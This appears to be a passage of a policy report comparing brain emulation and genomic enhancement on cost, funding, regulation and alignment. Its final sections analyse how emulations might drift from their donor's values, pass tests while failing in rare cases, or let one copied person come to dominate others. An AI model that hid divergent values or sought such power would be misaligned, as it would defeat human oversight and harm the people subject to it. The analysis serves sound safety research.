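The total is an informal estimate that excludes the computer needed to run the finished emulation, which might cost $350 million a year to rent. Its low end requires everything to go well. The total is broadly consistent with Schons's own estimate of tens of billions of dollars for the first human emulation, though his margin of error would allow hundreds of billions. This is weak confirmation because both figures assume that proofreading will be automated and that equipment will become cheaper or faster. By Schons's extrapolation, the connectome alone would cost more at current prices than his estimate for the whole emulation.

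Schons has also published the Brain Emulation Guesstimator, an interactive calculator for the budgets and timelines of emulation projects. Such a calculator can show which assumptions matter most, but it can't supply missing facts, such as how many plasticity measurements researchers will need. That number alone determines whether the plasticity experiments would be a minor expense or one of the largest.

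### Who pays for emulation research

The Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013, had a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. It took over related goals from the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 and aimed to simulate a rodent's brain. The work produced useful tools and data, but several of the original goals were harder to reach than its leaders expected. A large budget cannot make up for missing experimental data, which Zanichelli and colleagues argue is still the main barrier, rather than hardware or algorithms.

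Since then, most public money relevant to emulation has gone to mapping brains. *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, an opinion article in The Transmitter by the former manager of the MICrONS programme, lists three main funders of the female fly connectome. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research charity, paid for the imaging at its Janelia campus. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, supported the tracing tools through MICrONS, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for data analysis. The author says the map was almost never made because it depended on these funders' plans fitting together by chance.

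The NIH committed about $150 million over five years to the connectomics programme it started in 2023. That is more than Schons's $100 million for a whole mouse brain, although the programme aims to scan only about a thirtieth of one. The comparison is not exact, because the NIH money also pays for new methods and work on other species. Science Museum's *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today* reports that the NIH wants feasibility tests before it pays for a whole mouse brain. For the human brain, the NIH supports only a more modest effort to map single cells and where their fibres reach.

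Public funding in the United States has also become less secure. Eve Marder told The Transmitter that many of her colleagues are struggling to keep their laboratories open (*BRAIN Initiative researchers dream big amid shifts in leadership, funding*). She thinks ten-year plans may be a waste of effort when nobody knows what will happen to science funding next year.

Philanthropists pay for E11 Bio, a focused research organisation, which is a nonprofit that works towards a specific technical goal for a limited time. Such organisations typically start with $50 million to $100 million for five to seven years, according to *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*. Eon Systems, which built the virtual fly, is a private company, so it has to persuade investors that emulation will eventually make money.

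The former manager of MICrONS proposes a private institute with at least $1 billion to study intelligence in brains and machines. He thinks it could eventually support itself by founding companies. As evidence, he says researchers in the MICrONS programme started 12 companies that raised $170 million and have brought in $350 million through sales and similar deals. But companies that sell microscopes or AI tools could succeed without anyone building an emulation, so these results are better evidence for investing in the tools than in emulation.

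Brain-modelling budgets can easily be confused with emulation budgets, as in the case of Stanford University's new brain project. Researchers there plan to collect data for five years to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, though questions remain about whether the model is feasible or useful, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Monitor's *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov* (2026) reports that the philanthropists Mark and Mary Stevens and Clara Wu Tsai are supporting the project.

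The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, then remember and describe them. Researchers record their brain activity with powerful MRI scanners and with sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields. Neither method can distinguish individual neurons throughout the brain, and the project will not scan any synapses. It would therefore produce a simulation that predicts brain activity, not an emulation, so its budget should not count as emulation funding.

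Zanichelli and colleagues also say in their summary that global funding for basic neuroscience averaged roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years. This figure is easy to mistake for spending on emulation, and it looks too low even for basic neuroscience. They give no source, and the NIH's BRAIN Initiative alone had a budget of about $680 million in 2023. Informal estimates put spending on research into how brains compute at $1 billion to $4 billion a year, and on all neuroscience at about $30 billion, most of which goes to research on disease.

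Spending on emulation itself is much smaller, probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so a single donation of $100 million could match several years of current funding. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation's objectives, or fewer than 5,000 including overlapping fields.

### What genomic enhancement costs

Parents already pay for embryo screening, the weakest form of genomic enhancement. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nucleus Genomics charged about $6,000 to screen embryos for traits including IQ, and that Herasight charged up to $50,000. A cycle of IVF in the United States commonly costs another $15,000 to $25,000. If the first cycle succeeds, the total is roughly $21,000 to $75,000 per child, for an expected gain of a few IQ points.

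Benson-Tilsen very roughly estimates that a stronger method would cost $100,000 per child once it exists. At that price, using it for 1,000 children would cost $100 million, about as much as the fly or fish emulation that Schons proposes as a first step.

The cost of developing the stronger methods is harder to estimate. Better polygenic scores mostly require more data. If it cost $200 to read one volunteer's DNA and test their intelligence, a study of a million people would cost $200 million. The real cost could be lower, because medical research projects have already collected DNA from many people, some of whom would only need to take a better intelligence test.

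The laboratory work can't be priced in this way, because the main obstacle is an unsolved problem. A project to scan a human brain could buy more microscopes and estimate how long the work would take, but nobody can estimate how many experiments it will take to give a cell the right epigenetic marks. Extra money would let more teams try different methods, but one might succeed quickly or all might fail.

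Private investment in embryo editing is still small. Preventive, a US company that studies whether embryo editing can be made safe, raised $30 million, which MIT Technology Review described in October 2025 as the largest known investment in gene-edited babies. The company says it wants to prevent disease, not raise intelligence. Genomic enhancement also benefits from infertility and stem cell research that is funded for other purposes.

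Suppose the laboratory and animal work cost 30 times what Preventive has raised. Adding the study of a million people would bring the total research cost to about $1.1 billion. The real figure could be several times higher, especially if researchers had to follow many monkeys into old age.

### Whether emulation needs more money

The next table compares spending on both routes with spending on AI. The AI figure for 2026 comes from Tom's Hardware, which reported that year that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending, much of it for AI data centres.

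| Route | What the money covers | Amount | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | research aimed directly at emulation | low tens of millions a year | informal estimate |
| Emulation | NIH connectomics programme from 2023 | $150 million over five years | public commitment |
| Emulation | first human emulation | $5–41 billion | informal sum of the parts |
| Genomic enhancement | Preventive's funding by October 2025 | $30 million | reported investment |
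| Genomic enhancement | developing the stronger methods | perhaps $1 billion or more | informal illustration |
| Genomic enhancement | one child with embryo selection | $21,000–75,000 | reported and typical prices |
| Genomic enhancement | one child with stronger selection | $100,000 | Benson-Tilsen's informal estimate |
| AI | research and development worldwide | $100–200 billion a year | informal estimate |
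| AI | capital spending by four companies in 2026 | $725 billion | company plans |

The donor on LessWrong was probably right that emulation needs much more money. Even the low estimate for a human emulation is about five times the illustrative budget for genomic research, and it depends on a microscope that nobody has built and proofreading that costs almost nothing. Emulation would still cost more after the research is finished. At $100,000 per child, the high estimate for one emulation would cover genomic enhancement for about 400,000 children. A genomically enhanced adult would cost no more to employ than any other researcher of similar ability. Copying an emulation would spread its research cost over many minds, but each copy would need its own expensive hardware.

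The routes are closer in cost for a donor choosing what to fund next. Zanichelli and colleagues list useful emulation projects at every scale of funding. About $1 million could fill gaps in the electrical recordings of worms, flies or fish, and about $10 million could pay for recording and scanning 5 to 20 insects. Emulating a fly or making the first mouse connectome would cost $100 million or more. Only a full human emulation would need an international effort on the scale of CERN, costing more than $10 billion. In genomics, a large study of intelligence would also cost on the order of $100 million. A small donor could therefore contribute to either route, but emulation would need much larger donors later.

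Either programme would cost little compared with AI. The four technology companies plan capital spending of about $2 billion a day in 2026, so three weeks of it would cover the high estimate for a human emulation. But they expect AI to earn revenue soon, while an emulation might take decades. Governments and philanthropists are therefore more likely funders, and the most any of them has planned to spend on a comparable goal is €1 billion, for the Human Brain Project.

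## Which laws and rules each route meets

No country appears to have a law written for whole brain emulation. The work falls under laws on laboratory animals, dead bodies, assisted suicide, personal data and AI. By contrast, dozens of countries explicitly ban heritable changes to human DNA.

### Animal experiments

Work on worms and flies needs almost no permission. In the European Union, Directive 2010/63/EU covers only live vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives), so a laboratory can record from a fruit fly, alter its neurons and scan its brain without a licence for animal experiments. The directive covers larval fish once they feed independently, which zebrafish begin to do about five days after fertilisation.

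For mice, the rules depend on what happens before the scan. The directive regulates "procedures", meaning anything that may cause an animal at least as much pain or distress as a skilfully inserted needle. Killing an animal solely for its tissue isn't a procedure, although rules on breeding and humane killing still apply. A team that only wanted to map a mouse's wiring might avoid the full approval process, unless the authorities counted pumping fixative into an anaesthetised animal as a procedure. But emulation also needs recordings, perturbations and perhaps injected barcode viruses, all of which require an approved project. The researchers must show that no method would work without live animals, and use as few as possible.

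The directive also lists the purposes for which scientists may carry out procedures, such as basic research, medicine and conservation, and building an AI is not among them. A university's mouse emulation would probably qualify as basic research, but a company whose stated aim was a commercial AI would have a weaker case.

Two overlapping sets of rules cover animal research in the United States. The Animal Welfare Act covers warm-blooded animals but excludes rats, mice and birds bred for research (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Institutions that seek federal money for work on any vertebrate must also follow a Public Health Service policy (American Physiological Society, *How animal research is regulated*). A privately funded company that used only mice and zebrafish could therefore fall outside both, though many institutions also join a voluntary accreditation scheme.

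Rules on primates are much stricter. A macaque has about 6 billion neurons, so its brain would be a natural last test before a human one. The EU directive allows experiments on monkeys only if no other species would do, and only for basic research, work on serious human disease or conservation of the species. It bans experiments on great apes, except under an emergency clause.

In the United States, politics may limit primate research more than the law does. The NIH ended its chimpanzee research more than a decade ago and is now moving its last 33 chimpanzees to a sanctuary (Prada, *America's Last NIH Research Chimps Are Retiring*, 2026). The NIH and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have also promised to reduce medical testing on monkeys. In February 2026, OHSU's board prepared to vote on whether to negotiate turning the university's primate centre into a sanctuary (Willamette Week,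 *OHSU Board to Consider Turning Hillsboro Primate Research Center Into Sanctuary*, 2026). The centre is the largest of the seven national primate centres and holds about 5,000 animals. An OHSU professor argued that closing it would only move the research to less regulated institutions abroad. China is already expanding its primate facilities while US centres struggle with flat funding (The Transmitter, *U.S. national primate research centers face an uncertain future*, 2026).

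Britain plans to cut the use of dogs and primates in tests of human medicines by at least 35 percent by 2030, according to BBC News' *Government sets out plan to phase out animal experiments*. The target doesn't cover basic brain research, but it shows that policy is moving away from animal experiments.

These limits don't give either route an advantage. The stronger methods of genomic enhancement would probably also need tests on monkeys.

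### Scanning a donated brain

Every US state has some version of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, which lets adults leave their bodies or organs to research. If someone leaves no instructions, relatives can usually decide. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Human Tissue Act 2004 requires consent for research on tissue from the dead and a licence for the premises that store it. Brain banks already work under these laws, and a team scanning a whole brain could do the same.

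US research ethics rules mostly don't cover research on the dead. The Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people, defines a human subject as a living individual, so scanning a dead donor's brain is not human-subjects research and does not need an ethics board's approval under the rule. The rule would apply if researchers interviewed the donor or recorded their brain activity before death, which they would have to do to check whether an emulation matched a particular person. Health privacy law also protects a patient's medical records for 50 years after death.

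These laws were designed for tissue and barely cover what someone might later compute from it. The Human Tissue Authority, the British regulator, treats photographs and electronic images as outside the Human Tissue Act 2004. A person who agreed to "medical research" might therefore become the source of an emulation without hearing of the idea. A careful project would ask donors whether anyone may run a model of their brain, how many copies may exist and who may switch them off. It is unclear who could enforce the answers after the donor's death.

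Donated brains are the easiest to obtain legally, but they are among the worst to scan, mainly because they usually reach a laboratory hours after death, when their fine structure has already begun to break down. Song, the founder of the brain preservation company Nectome, puts the limit for high-quality preservation at 12 minutes after death (Song (2026), in *Less Dead*).

### Scanning someone who is dying

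Pumping in fixative would work best if it started before the heart stops, while blood still reaches every part of the brain. But doing this to a living person kills them, and consent is generally no defence to homicide. Assisted-dying laws in the United States do not change this, because they only let a terminally ill patient take a prescribed drug. Oregon's law states that it does not authorise lethal injection or mercy killing by anyone else.

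In 2018, MIT Technology Review reported that the startup Nectome planned to connect terminally ill people to a heart-lung machine and pump preserving chemicals into them while they were alive under general anaesthesia. Nectome believed that California's assisted-dying law would allow this, which was doubtful because the law also requires patients to take the lethal drug themselves. *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the MIT Media Lab ended a subcontract with the company after the article, and that Nectome had taken more than $200,000 in deposits. The lab publicly gave scientific grounds for its decision, saying that nobody knew whether any method preserved everything that memory depends on.

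Nectome's current plan avoids the homicide problem by starting preservation only after a nurse or doctor has declared the client dead. The death has to be scheduled to meet the 12-minute limit, so clients must use assisted dying. Harms's *Nectome* describes the steps in Oregon. Two doctors must each find that the patient has less than six months to live. The patient must make two spoken requests, at least 15 days apart, and a witnessed written request. They then mix and drink the drugs themselves while the surgical team waits in the next room.

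Harms supports Nectome and bought two of its preservations, but he points out a serious weakness because the drugs can take hours to cause death, and the brain may run low on oxygen during that time. Doctors in Canada, Spain and the Netherlands are allowed to inject the drugs, which is faster. Nectome had tested its method on pigs but had not preserved a client as of April 2026. Harms gives a 45 percent chance that full preservation will be impossible in at least a quarter of cases.

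He suggests that ideally a machine would keep oxygenated blood flowing to the brain while doctors declared the patient dead. This would probably require a change in the law, because most US states define death as the irreversible end of either circulation and breathing or all brain function, and a patient whose brain still had a working blood supply might meet neither definition.

More places are allowing assisted dying. New York became the thirteenth US state to legalise it, according to PBS's *More states legalize medically assisted suicide for terminal patients*, and Oregon and Vermont accept patients from other states. However, a project could not choose its ideal subject under these laws, because a willing but healthy 45-year-old scientist would not qualify. Some patients who do qualify have diseases that damage the brain. One Oregon resident in the PBS report has a tumour in his right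 frontal lobe.

A company that profits from a scheduled death also takes on legal risks. Oregon makes it a serious crime to pressure a patient into requesting lethal drugs. Switzerland punishes anyone who assists a suicide from selfish motives, which might create legal problems for a paid service even if it acted only after the client died.

A generic emulation would avoid some of this because it doesn't have to copy a particular person. Its builders could combine donated brains with small samples from surgical patients, but they would still want at least a few brains preserved within minutes of death.

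### Privacy and AI law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to dead people's data, though member states may add their own rules. It would still cover data about living people whom the donor remembered. If a friend of the donor asked the emulation's owner to delete all personal data about that friend, the owner would have no way to find and remove it from trillions of synapses.

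Several US states now protect neural data. Colorado and California amended their consumer privacy laws in 2024 to cover information produced by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. A scan of fixed tissue appears not to be covered, because it measures structure rather than activity. Recordings from living patients could be covered, but the laws are aimed mainly at companies that sell headsets and similar devices.

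The EU's AI Act might apply to a finished emulation. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as content or decisions. A human emulation that answered questions would probably qualify. Its owners could object that a copied brain is neither machine learning nor a logic-based program, the Act's examples of inference, but this objection looks weak because the definition depends on what a system does.

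The Act also regulates general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. It adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Most of an emulation's knowledge would come from the donor's life rather than from computing, so only the computing used to fit the emulation to data might count toward this threshold.

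If fitting means running the whole model repeatedly, the total could quickly pass the threshold of 10^25 operations. The detailed five-compartment model needs about 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second of brain time, so it would reach the threshold after simulating about eight days. The event-driven version needs about 3.2 × 10^17 and would reach it after simulating about a year. A project that fitted its neurons separately on small pieces of tissue might stay below the threshold. However, the European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, so using little training computation would not guarantee exemption from the stricter duties.

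Some of the Act's duties would make little sense for an emulation. For example, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content used in training, which for an emulation might mean a lifetime of books and conversations. More importantly, the Act exempts systems developed and used only for scientific research, so a laboratory could build and run a human emulation in private without meeting most of the Act's requirements. Those requirements would begin to matter when someone sold access to the emulation or used it for work other than research.

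California's 2025 law on frontier AI is less likely to apply to brain emulations. It covers models trained on a broad data set with more than 10^26 operations, and a scanned brain doesn't fit that description well.

Proposed bans on superintelligence might have more effect. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The statement describes superintelligence by what it can do, regardless of how it is built. An emulation that thought like one ordinary person would not qualify, but a much faster or improved version might.

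A draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute a month later would also restrict hardware, by monitoring any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors. A human emulation might need 20,000 of them, so its builders would need the inspectors' agreement even if the treaty was not written with emulation in mind. Neither proposal is law.

### Whether an emulation would have rights

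Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects. Lawyers for an emulation could argue that a copied human isn't an AI, but a court might then treat it as an inanimate object. Most other states have no rule on the question, and no court has recognised a computer program as a person with rights of its own.

The Common Rule would probably not protect an emulation, because an emulation is unlikely to count as a living individual. This leaves the builders with a very light regulatory burden, and researchers could do experiments on the emulation that they could never do on the donor. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* warns that an emulation without rights could be destructively edited.

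Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, has made the best-known proposals for how people should treat emulations. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), he proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals. People should assume that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the animal it copies, and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse.

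He argues for caution because he expects people to keep disagreeing about whether software can suffer and thinks nobody will find an easy way to prove it. Treating a suffering program as an object could do great harm, whereas treating an unfeeling one kindly would waste some effort. He suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems, according to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*.

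This advice would sometimes conflict with the purpose of the research. An emulated mouse without a pain system is a less faithful copy, and researchers could not use it to test a painkiller. The principle would also cover many experiments, since researchers check emulations by disturbing them thousands of times. One compromise would be to apply the rules that already govern the living animal. Work on a simulated mouse would then need project approval, while work on a simulated fly would not. However, copying and restarting emulations would make it hard to count the animals a project had used.

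Sandberg applies the same caution to people. He compares a destructive scan to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. He also worries that a flawed early scan might produce a brain-damaged emulation that its makers would have a duty to look after. Switching it off would be wrong if it would be wrong to do the same to a human patient in that condition. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his warning that this could leave many emulated "patients" who use up resources with no realistic chance of a cure. At $350 million a year for the hardware, even one such patient would be a heavy expense for a project that accepted this duty, though Sandberg leaves open whether its makers could store the emulation instead and try again.

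Copying creates other legal problems. Sandberg asks whether a contract or a marriage binds both copies, whether each is guilty of a crime committed before the copying, and how they should divide the original's property. If copies are cheap to make and each has a vote, someone could win an election by copying themselves. Death also becomes a matter of degree, because an emulation restored from yesterday's backup has lost only a day of memories. Sandberg doubts that existing ethical systems can handle this well.

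Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that protecting emulations is a matter for institutions more than for individual conscience. This seems right, because emulations couldn't leave, call for help or hide their thoughts from whoever owns the computer. In its *Ethics Framework*, the Carboncopies Foundation commits to settling questions of identity, moral status and responsibility before the technology matures. But the framework is voluntary, and no regulator has adopted Sandberg's principles.

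### Changing inherited DNA

Genomic enhancement faces stricter laws at its most important step, starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. In a 2020 survey of national policies, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited this, a few of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it.

In the United States, a clinic would need the FDA's permission to test an edited embryo in a pregnancy. The main barrier is a rider, a short clause attached to the annual budget law, that bars the agency from acknowledging any application involving an embryo created or modified to include a heritable genetic change. The law treats such applications as never received. Congress has renewed the rider every year since 2015, including for the 2026 fiscal year. The rider does not make it a crime to edit embryos in a dish. Another rider bars federal funding for research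 that destroys embryos, but private money can pay for it in most states.

The rider would probably block more than gene editing. The FDA has applied it to mitochondrial replacement, in which doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg and edit no genes. The FDA would likely apply it to an embryo with hand-picked chromosomes too. Its response to iterated meiotic selection, in which technicians select among natural recombinations, is less certain, but the agency would almost certainly claim authority over cells that had spent months in a laboratory.

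The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty that about 30 countries have ratified, forbids interventions intended to change the genome of a person's descendants. It permits other genetic changes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, so it rules out editing genes in a healthy adult's brain to raise intelligence. Neither Britain nor Germany has signed the treaty, but both have strict laws of their own.

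In Britain, placing an embryo with altered DNA in a woman is a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years, with an exception for mitochondrial disease. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act also requires that the egg come from a woman's ovaries and the sperm from a man's testes. This rules out having children from laboratory-made eggs and sperm, and so blocks repeated selection even without gene editing. Scientists with a licence can edit embryos for research, but can't grow them for more than 14 days.

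Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 punishes altering the human germline (the cells that pass DNA to children) with up to five years in prison. In 2021, China made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Chinese scientists already had guidelines against germline editing when He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine without a licence. Chinese ethics guidelines from 2024 also rule out clinical use of germline editing.

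In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their statement has no legal force. Even if governments adopted the moratorium, it might delay the stronger methods very little, since they could easily need another ten years of laboratory work. The greater risk for supporters of heritable editing is that a temporary ban becomes permanent.

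Companies can also look for more permissive countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, the US embryo-editing company, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Parents might travel too, as they already do for other fertility treatments. But a programme that depended on one small country could lose its legal basis after a single scandal.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen acknowledges another objection to germline engineering, that the child can't consent. He answers that parents could choose a genome that makes the child unusually healthy and sane. Emulation also raises a consent problem, because the donor can agree to the scan but the emulation can't agree to its own creation. The emulation may also have no legal rights, whereas a child with an enhanced genome would have the same rights as any other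 child.

### Screening embryos

The rules for choosing among embryos are much looser in the United States. No federal law limits the traits parents may select for, so companies can openly sell IQ predictions. Professional guidelines advise against the practice but don't bind parents.

Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for listed purposes, mainly to avoid serious disease, and intelligence isn't one of them. However, the Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British couples had got around this by obtaining their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to a US company for ranking. Germany permits embryo testing only when there is a high risk of serious hereditary disease, or to detect serious damage likely to cause a miscarriage or stillbirth.

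Selecting embryos for intelligence is therefore legal in the largest market for it, but it is the form of genomic enhancement that matters least for producing exceptional researchers.

### Is emulation less regulated?

| Stage | Emulation | Genomic enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | almost no rules for flies; the usual approvals for most work on mice and fish | stem-cell and embryo research is legal in much of the world, with limits on funding and time |
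| Primate tests | strict limits and a shrinking US supply | the same |
| Human material | consent to donate a brain | consent to use DNA, eggs, sperm or embryos |
| Weaker version | no specific rules for partial or generic models | IQ screening is legal in the United States, illegal in British and German clinics |
| Creating the first highly capable mind | fixation only after legal death, probably an assisted one | blocked in the United States; a crime in Britain, Germany and China |
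| Using the result | AI law may apply; the emulation probably has no rights | ordinary law; the child has full rights |

The LessWrong donor's suggestion that emulation might face less regulation is correct for the decisive step of each route. A team with enough money could legally preserve, scan and emulate a volunteer's brain in Oregon once the volunteer was legally dead, but it could not legally start a pregnancy with a heavily edited embryo in the United States or in most other countries with advanced biology.

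But only part of emulation's advantage is likely to last. The rules for donated brains are light because they also serve medical schools and disease research, and an emulation project would give governments little reason to tighten them. Nobody has built a human emulation, so no legislature has had to decide whether the owner of a running one may copy it, sell its work or delete it. The first convincing human emulation would probably lead legislatures to set such rules, much as He's experiment led China to add a new crime to its law. A successful mouse emulation might do so even earlier.

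New laws might regulate emulation without stopping it. They might give emulations rights, which would protect the emulations but make them less useful to an owner who wanted to run a thousand copies. Or they might treat emulations as advanced AI and require licences and inspections. Investors can't know which approach lawmakers will take, so the lack of rules is also a risk for them.

Regulation gives a donor choosing a grant today little reason to prefer one route over the other. Researchers can legally record from zebrafish, scan mice, improve polygenic scores and induce meiosis in human stem cells. The law becomes a major obstacle to genomic enhancement only when someone wants to start a pregnancy, and the stronger methods aren't ready for that yet.

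## Whether an emulation would be an aligned AI

An accurate emulation would begin with the values of the person it copied. Few critics dispute that a perfect copy of a decent person would be decent at first, but critics doubt that researchers could make such a copy, or that it would stay decent once people could duplicate it, speed it up and edit it. Some also argue that the research would produce dangerous AI well before it produced an emulation.

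### What proponents hope for

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports early-stage technologies, held workshops on emulation and AI safety in 2023 and 2024. Its chief executive, Allison Duettmann, chaired both with Anders Sandberg. The report on the first, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), describes emulation as a way to make software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Duettmann and Sandberg wanted to know whether researchers could speed up emulation enough for aligned software to exist by the time unaligned AGI became a danger. This could work only if AGI does not arrive very soon and a concerted effort can make emulation arrive much sooner without creating new risks or ethical problems.

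The second workshop had a broader aim. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) describes how emulation might produce aligned software directly or help people align other AI. Participants discussed detailed copies of brains and "low-fidelity" versions that would rely on existing brain maps, animal models and AI. They also discussed applying what scientists learn about empathy to ordinary AI. In its summary, Foresight Institute suggests that emulation could help with alignment by improving people's understanding of human nature. The less detailed approaches might be quicker, but they weaken the main argument for emulation, because a model inherits human values only if it copies the parts of the brain that produce them.

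In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) of Eon Systems writes that a successful upload should feel like the original person and keep that person's values, relationships and moral intuitions. He adds that it could think faster than a biological brain and so keep up with AI. He contrasts this with a future in which a few laboratories build opaque systems and everyone else hopes they are aligned. Eon's fly can't form long-term memories and is no evidence for any of these claims.

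The Carboncopies Foundation treats it as an open question whether emulation would reduce the risk from AI, by helping people keep pace with it, or make the risk worse. Its founder, Randal Koene, raised the question at the foundation's 2019 workshop, which Wiley (2019) summarises in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, doubted that people could keep pace and compared the idea to helping horses compete with cars.

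Salamon gives a more detailed strategy in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with AI. People have long experience of judging one another, so they could prepare rules and institutions for emulations before the first one exists. A project could then copy researchers it trusted and have them work on making AGI safe.

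This plan depends heavily on emulations running much faster than people. If a project were four years ahead of its rivals and its emulations ran 1,000 times faster than people, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time before anyone caught up. But on current hardware, a detailed emulation could run at only about five times human speed, even by an optimistic estimate, so the same lead would give it 20 years. The project could run more copies instead, but each might need 20,000 processors.

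Salamon also points out that faster computers would speed up emulated researchers along with the AI programs they study. Unlike biological researchers, they would not find those programs harder to follow with each generation of hardware. This advantage also depends on future hardware running emulations much faster than people.

A more modest proposal is to study an emulation as a working example of human values. Researchers could present it with a moral dilemma, restore it to its earlier state, change one detail and ask again. They would need only a few copies, which wouldn't have to run fast. However, psychologists can already question living people, and language models trained on human writing can already generate detailed descriptions of human values. An emulation would add a complete record of what happened in the brain during each judgement. To learn from that record, researchers would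 have to work out how billions of neurons represent a value, and they would need many donors to find out which results hold for people in general.

### Whether the copy would have the person's values

A person's wants depend heavily on structures below the cortex, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, which help produce hunger, fear, attachment and sympathy. These regions contain perhaps a few thousand groups of neurons that do different jobs, whereas the circuits of the cortex are more alike from one area to another. By one informal estimate, researchers characterise about ten of these groups in detail each year, so 3,000 would take 300 years. A team might therefore model the cortex well but get the drives wrong, producing an emulation that could speak and reason fluently but care about the wrong things.

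A small change to the brain can alter how a person behaves and feels. Some people with Parkinson's disease begin gambling compulsively when they take drugs that imitate dopamine, and often stop gambling after they stop taking the drugs. Antidepressants change emotional responses. People taking these drugs can usually still hold a conversation, so an emulation with comparable errors might seem normal at first.

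Errors in the rules of plasticity are harder to detect because they build up as the emulation learns. Modellers may also have to use machine learning to fill in rules they can't measure, by training the emulation until it performs well. This training makes the emulation more capable but not necessarily more human, because many different mechanisms can produce competent behaviour. An emulation built this way might act like its donor for 30 seconds and then gradually diverge.

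Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, similarly thinks that a crude technology producing "a distorted human-ish mind" would probably come before one good enough to preserve someone's beliefs, desires and personality. Wiley reports that Tallinn worried about an "uncanny valley" of very capable emulations that aren't quite human. Losing part of its humanity might give such an emulation an advantage over more faithful copies.

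Proponents can reply that errors usually make a complex system work worse, so a brain with thousands of wrong parameters is more likely to be confused than brilliant and ruthless. This is probably true if nobody corrects the errors, but the builders would keep correcting them until the emulation could do useful work. They would notice a failure to reason sooner than a slight loss of sympathy, so the remaining errors would tend to be those that don't reduce ability.

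Restarting the emulation often could limit drift. If it always began from the same saved state and ran for only an hour, errors in its learning rules would have little time to change it. Some supporters suggest dividing a large problem among many short runs that pass notes to one another. But a researcher who forgets everything each hour can't develop an idea over months, and it isn't clear that notes would make up for this. Very short runs might also offer little that a language model doesn't already provide.

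Testing could catch some distortions, especially if the questions the donor answers before the scan include moral choices. The testers could reset the emulation between tests so that it wouldn't remember the earlier ones. But passing every test would be only limited evidence against rare failures. If an emulation passes n independent tests, the testers can be 95 percent confident that it would fail less than about 3/n of the time. A thousand hour-long tests, at $40,000 an hour, would cost $40 million, and an emulation that passed them all might still fail in about one of every 333 similar situations.

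Testing for drift would be far more expensive, since each trial might have to last a simulated year and cost about $350 million. Testers would also need to separate faults in the model from ordinary change, because a living person's values can change in a year too, especially after an experience as strange as waking up inside a computer.

### Whether a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy

Even if an emulation were a perfect copy of a person, nobody knows how it would behave once it could copy itself or edit its own motives. We have learned to judge character from people who have bodies, depend on others, eventually die, and have roughly the same physical and mental powers as those around them. At the Carboncopies workshop, Koene raised the possibility that a single malicious person, once emulated, could come to dominate everyone else.

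Copying one person also makes a mistake in selection more dangerous. Suppose that, even with careful selection, 1 percent of the people chosen would abuse great power. Among 1,000 different people, about ten would be untrustworthy, and the other 990 could watch them. With 1,000 copies of one person, there is a 1 percent chance that every copy is untrustworthy. A project could reduce this danger by emulating many donors, but it would have to pay for many scans and would lose some of the easy coordination that Salamon expects among copies of one person.

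The people who control the computer may be more dangerous than the emulation. Salamon describes saving a copy of an emulation when it is most productive and restarting from that copy whenever its mood changes. A dictator could use the same method to keep a workforce permanently loyal. Even if the workers began with good values, they would be restarted before they could act on any doubts.

The case for trusting an emulation depends on it working as a human brain does, so changing how it works to make it more intelligent would weaken that case. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that changing one part has unexpected effects on others, and warns that editing could quickly make an emulation inhuman. A cautious project might make one small change at a time and ask unmodified copies to judge the result, though they might struggle to judge a mind much more intelligent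 than their own.

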